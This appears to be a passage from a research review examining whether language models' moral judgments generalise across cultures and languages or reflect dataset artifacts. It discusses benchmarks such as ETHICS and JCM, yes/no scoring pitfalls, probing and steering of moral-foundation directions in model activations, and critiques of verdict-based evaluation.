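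Jinnai came closest to separating shared morality from shared artifacts by crossing the dataset's country of origin with the language. But each scenario's writers and judges came from the same cultural group, so the results can't separate the effect of who wrote a scenario from the effect of who judged it. The missing data are Japanese judgments of the ETHICS scenarios and American, Canadian or British judgments of the JCM scenarios.

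Li and colleagues tested 13 models on AITA posts and Chinese dilemmas. When the story and the reasoning were in the same language, 12 of the models blamed the author less often than the forum did, and all 13 blamed the author in fewer of the Chinese dilemmas than were labelled that way. On average, the models blamed the author in 39.6% of the AITA posts, compared with 53.6% for the forum, and in 29.7% of the Chinese dilemmas, compared with 50% in the labels.

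This pattern is more likely a tendency of the models than a property of morality, because it appears with both datasets but differs from both sets of human labels. The models may have learned that AITA users usually side with the poster, although users did this less often in the posts that Li and colleagues selected. The Chinese 50% comes from converting a benchmark's right and wrong options into verdicts, so it isn't a poll result either. Li and colleagues caution that the two datasets differ in source, style and topic, so differences between them are not necessarily cultural.

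The same moral judgment can be a "yes" in one language and a "no" in another. In English, "yes" in reply to "Isn't this wrong?" normally means that it is wrong, but in languages such as Japanese, "yes" can confirm the negative and mean that it isn't. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave up to 105 short moral stories to eight models in six languages and collected about 1.1 million replies. After negative questions, judgments inferred from the opening "yes" or "no" had a median correlation of only 0.67 with those inferred from the whole sentence in the same reply. The whole-sentence judgments correlated at 0.94 with the judgments models gave in free sentences. Scoring only the first word could therefore make a difference in grammar look like a moral difference.

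Huang and colleagues also subtracted each language's consensus on each story to see what was distinctive about each model. When models chose between labels that named the judgment, a model's pattern was closest to its own pattern in another language in 39 of 48 cases, compared with five expected by chance. Models seem to keep some of their own tendencies across languages rather than adopting those of local speakers. But the number fell to 15 when models answered in free sentences, so the answer format probably accounts for part of the similarity.

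### Unrelated datasets, local scenarios and edited pairs

Another way to detect artifacts is to hold out a whole lineage, meaning all the datasets that share sources or were built from one another, such as Social Chemistry and Moral Stories. Suppose a classifier scores 95% on new examples from its own American lineage, 86% on an unrelated American one and 84% on a Japanese one. Nine of the 11 points are lost between the two American lineages, which suggests artifacts. If it scored 94% on the unrelated American lineage and still scored 84% on the Japanese one, a difference in morality would be more plausible, though language and translation could also contribute.

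The tests of Mformer on four unseen datasets come closest to separating shared morality from shared artifacts, but Mformer identifies moral foundations rather than giving verdicts, and one of the four datasets draws on AITA, as does Mformer's training data. The Japanese datasets don't yet offer a good comparison, because the commonsense part of the larger one is based on JCM. To test prompted models, researchers would need new scenarios, because any published dataset may already be in the models' training data.

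Local writers also raise topics that foreign writers wouldn't think of. If a model trained on American labels does well on scenarios that Japanese people wrote and judged, American phrasing that survived translation can't be the reason. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may not know the relevant facts about Japan. Researchers should also compare a low score with how often a second Japanese panel reproduces the labels. JCM supplies local scenarios and judgments, and the nearest published test evaluates GPT-4 Turbo on its 244 Japan-specific sentences. But Ohashi and colleagues chose those sentences because they require knowledge of Japan, not because Americans would judge them differently.

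Contrast sets written separately in each language would combine these advantages. Local writers would make small edits that reverse their own community's verdict. A model that relies on artifacts would get about half of the sentences right in every language. A model that had learned American morality would change its verdict when an edit replaced a baby's medicine with alcohol, but might not when the edit matters mainly in Japan, such as one that has someone get into a public bath still covered in soap.

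JCM already contains pairs like these, and one of Jinnai's preliminary checks used them. The reward model used to pick the better chat replies for CALM2's training scored the acceptable sentence higher in 69.2% of the pairs with opposite labels, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of what it had learned therefore carried over to Japanese, even though its training included very little of the language. However, a sentence about giving a baby medicine may simply be more pleasant than one about giving it alcohol, and a reward model could score it higher for that reason.

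### A moral direction inside a model

Researchers have also looked for evidence in the vectors that models compute. A model that clearly separates right from wrong internally may seem less likely to depend on quirks of wording. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, found what they called a "moral direction" in a version of BERT. The method, which Hämmerl and colleagues later applied to five languages, scores phrases along the direction that best separates verbs such as "steal" and "help".

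The scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 Mechanical Turk workers from various countries. Without training on ETHICS, the method also picked the more acceptable sentence in 84.2% of 966 ETHICS pairs. This is good evidence that ordinary text contains information about what people condemn. But the correlation was at best moderate for randomly chosen verbs, so the method depends on starting from verbs researchers already knew to be morally positive or negative.

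The two groups also disagreed on some questions, although their correlations with BERT's scores were nearly equal. About half of the students said one should eat meat, compared with 90% of the Mechanical Turk workers. About 15% of the students and 50% of the workers said yes to having a gun in self-defence. BERT scored both actions clearly negative, at −0.6 for eating meat and −0.7 for having the gun. A direction can therefore match two groups equally well overall and still be much closer to one of them on a disputed question. Schramowski and colleagues warn that BERT may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of this century.

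Hämmerl and colleagues found that the same method can confuse words from different languages. Their multilingual model gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" (pure poison) a positive score of 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. A German-only model scored it −0.61.

Hämmerl and colleagues also examined an existing model trained to give a sentence and its translations similar vectors. Its moral scores in different languages agreed with each other more closely than any model's scores agreed with people's ratings. They conclude that this training had probably made the other languages artificially similar to English. A model's moral scores can therefore agree across languages because of its training, even if speakers of those languages disagree.

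### The probing studies of 2026

More recent work separates the moral foundations from one another. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models from American, French and Chinese developers. To find a direction for care, for example, they averaged a model's internal vectors for vignettes about care, subtracted the average for vignettes about breaches of social convention, and scaled the result to length 1. They then measured how far Reddit comments lay along this direction.

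Yu and colleagues detected all five foundations in all seven models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the models had acquired these distinctions from general text. But the separation was sometimes weak. Yu and colleagues report only that AUROC was above 0.55 in every case, where chance is 0.50, and they measured it at whichever layer separated the comments best.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, they changed the model's internal vector *h* while it was answering a questionnaire:

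*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where *v* is the direction for a foundation and α sets the strength and sign of the push. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to α. Pushing models toward care and away from authority also moved their answers on a different values questionnaire in the predicted direction in 76% of cases. The directions evidently capture more than the wording of one test.

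All of this was in English, and the Reddit labels came mostly from liberal undergraduates at one American university. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may reflect cultural and annotator biases and that the results may not hold for other languages or moral systems. A questionnaire about how much care matters also doesn't show whether the model would condemn a particular act.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. Each probe learned to tell neutral sentences from sentences about one moral foundation, with liberty as the sixth. All six reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, though with only 16 test sentences the true figure could be as low as 79%. Accuracy was already at least 94% in the first layer, where a model has done little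 to combine words, so vocabulary alone may be enough for this task.

The six directions also partly overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. This overlap could reflect moral content or emotional intensity, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate them. The sentences are another possible source of artifacts, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated them from handwritten examples.

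On longer stories about dilemmas, the directions ranked the moral text above a neutral counterpart more than 90% of the time, but the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance when they used the thresholds learned from single sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson derived the directions again from 30 vignettes written by psychologists, the new directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original ones. Five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate, so the true similarity may be higher, but these figures are weak evidence that the directions are independent of the dataset.

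None of these studies can establish whose morality a model has learned. If A and B agree on 93.9% of scenarios, a direction that separates A's verdicts perfectly will also separate B's with 93.9% accuracy. A better test would use many scenarios on which A and B disagree, and train one probe on A's verdicts and another on B's. If the model contains both sets of verdicts, researchers could shift its activations along each direction and measure which changes its answers more.

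*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) suggests testing whether a direction found in English also changes a model's answers in other languages. Success would show that the model uses related representations for those languages, but not that their speakers share a morality, as the model trained on translations illustrates.

### Is predicting verdicts the wrong target?

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object to the way researchers usually test moral competence. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that all but one tested verdicts. Of these, 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, while only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. They argue that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so these questions may have no single correct answer for a model to match.

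*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) adds an analogy with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic problems would be bad at mathematics, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. In the same way, a model could predict every popular moral verdict without being able to reason about morality.

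This is a strong objection to treating accuracy as a measure of moral competence, but it has less force against the narrower claim that a classifier trained in one society can predict judgments in another. For that claim, reproducing people's mistakes counts as success. Reasonable disagreement isn't an obstacle either, as long as researchers keep each community's labels separate and don't treat one set as the truth.

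Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict also requires deciding whose standards to use. Kilov and colleagues had 590 people compare answers to 12 published vignettes on five points, including how well each answer identified the morally relevant features. On that point, people preferred GPT-4o's answers to human ones at a rate equivalent to about 58% of direct comparisons, even though the researchers picked the best of four to six human answers for each vignette. None of the six models did significantly worse than people on any of the five points. But 69% of the raters lived in the United States or Canada. Raters elsewhere might have preferred answers that gave more weight to family duty, so ratings of reasoning need the same cross-cultural checks as verdicts.

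A second experiment raises a problem for verdict prediction too. Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios that hid the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones. Several of the six models tested were now significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant details. Newer models have replaced all six, but most benchmarks still don't test this skill, because the scenario's writer has already chosen which details to include.

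That choice can also build one community's morality into a test that another community labels. An American who writes about someone taking a sibling's car will probably mention whether the sibling agreed, but perhaps not which of them is older. Labelers who think seniority matters then have to judge the case without knowing who is older.
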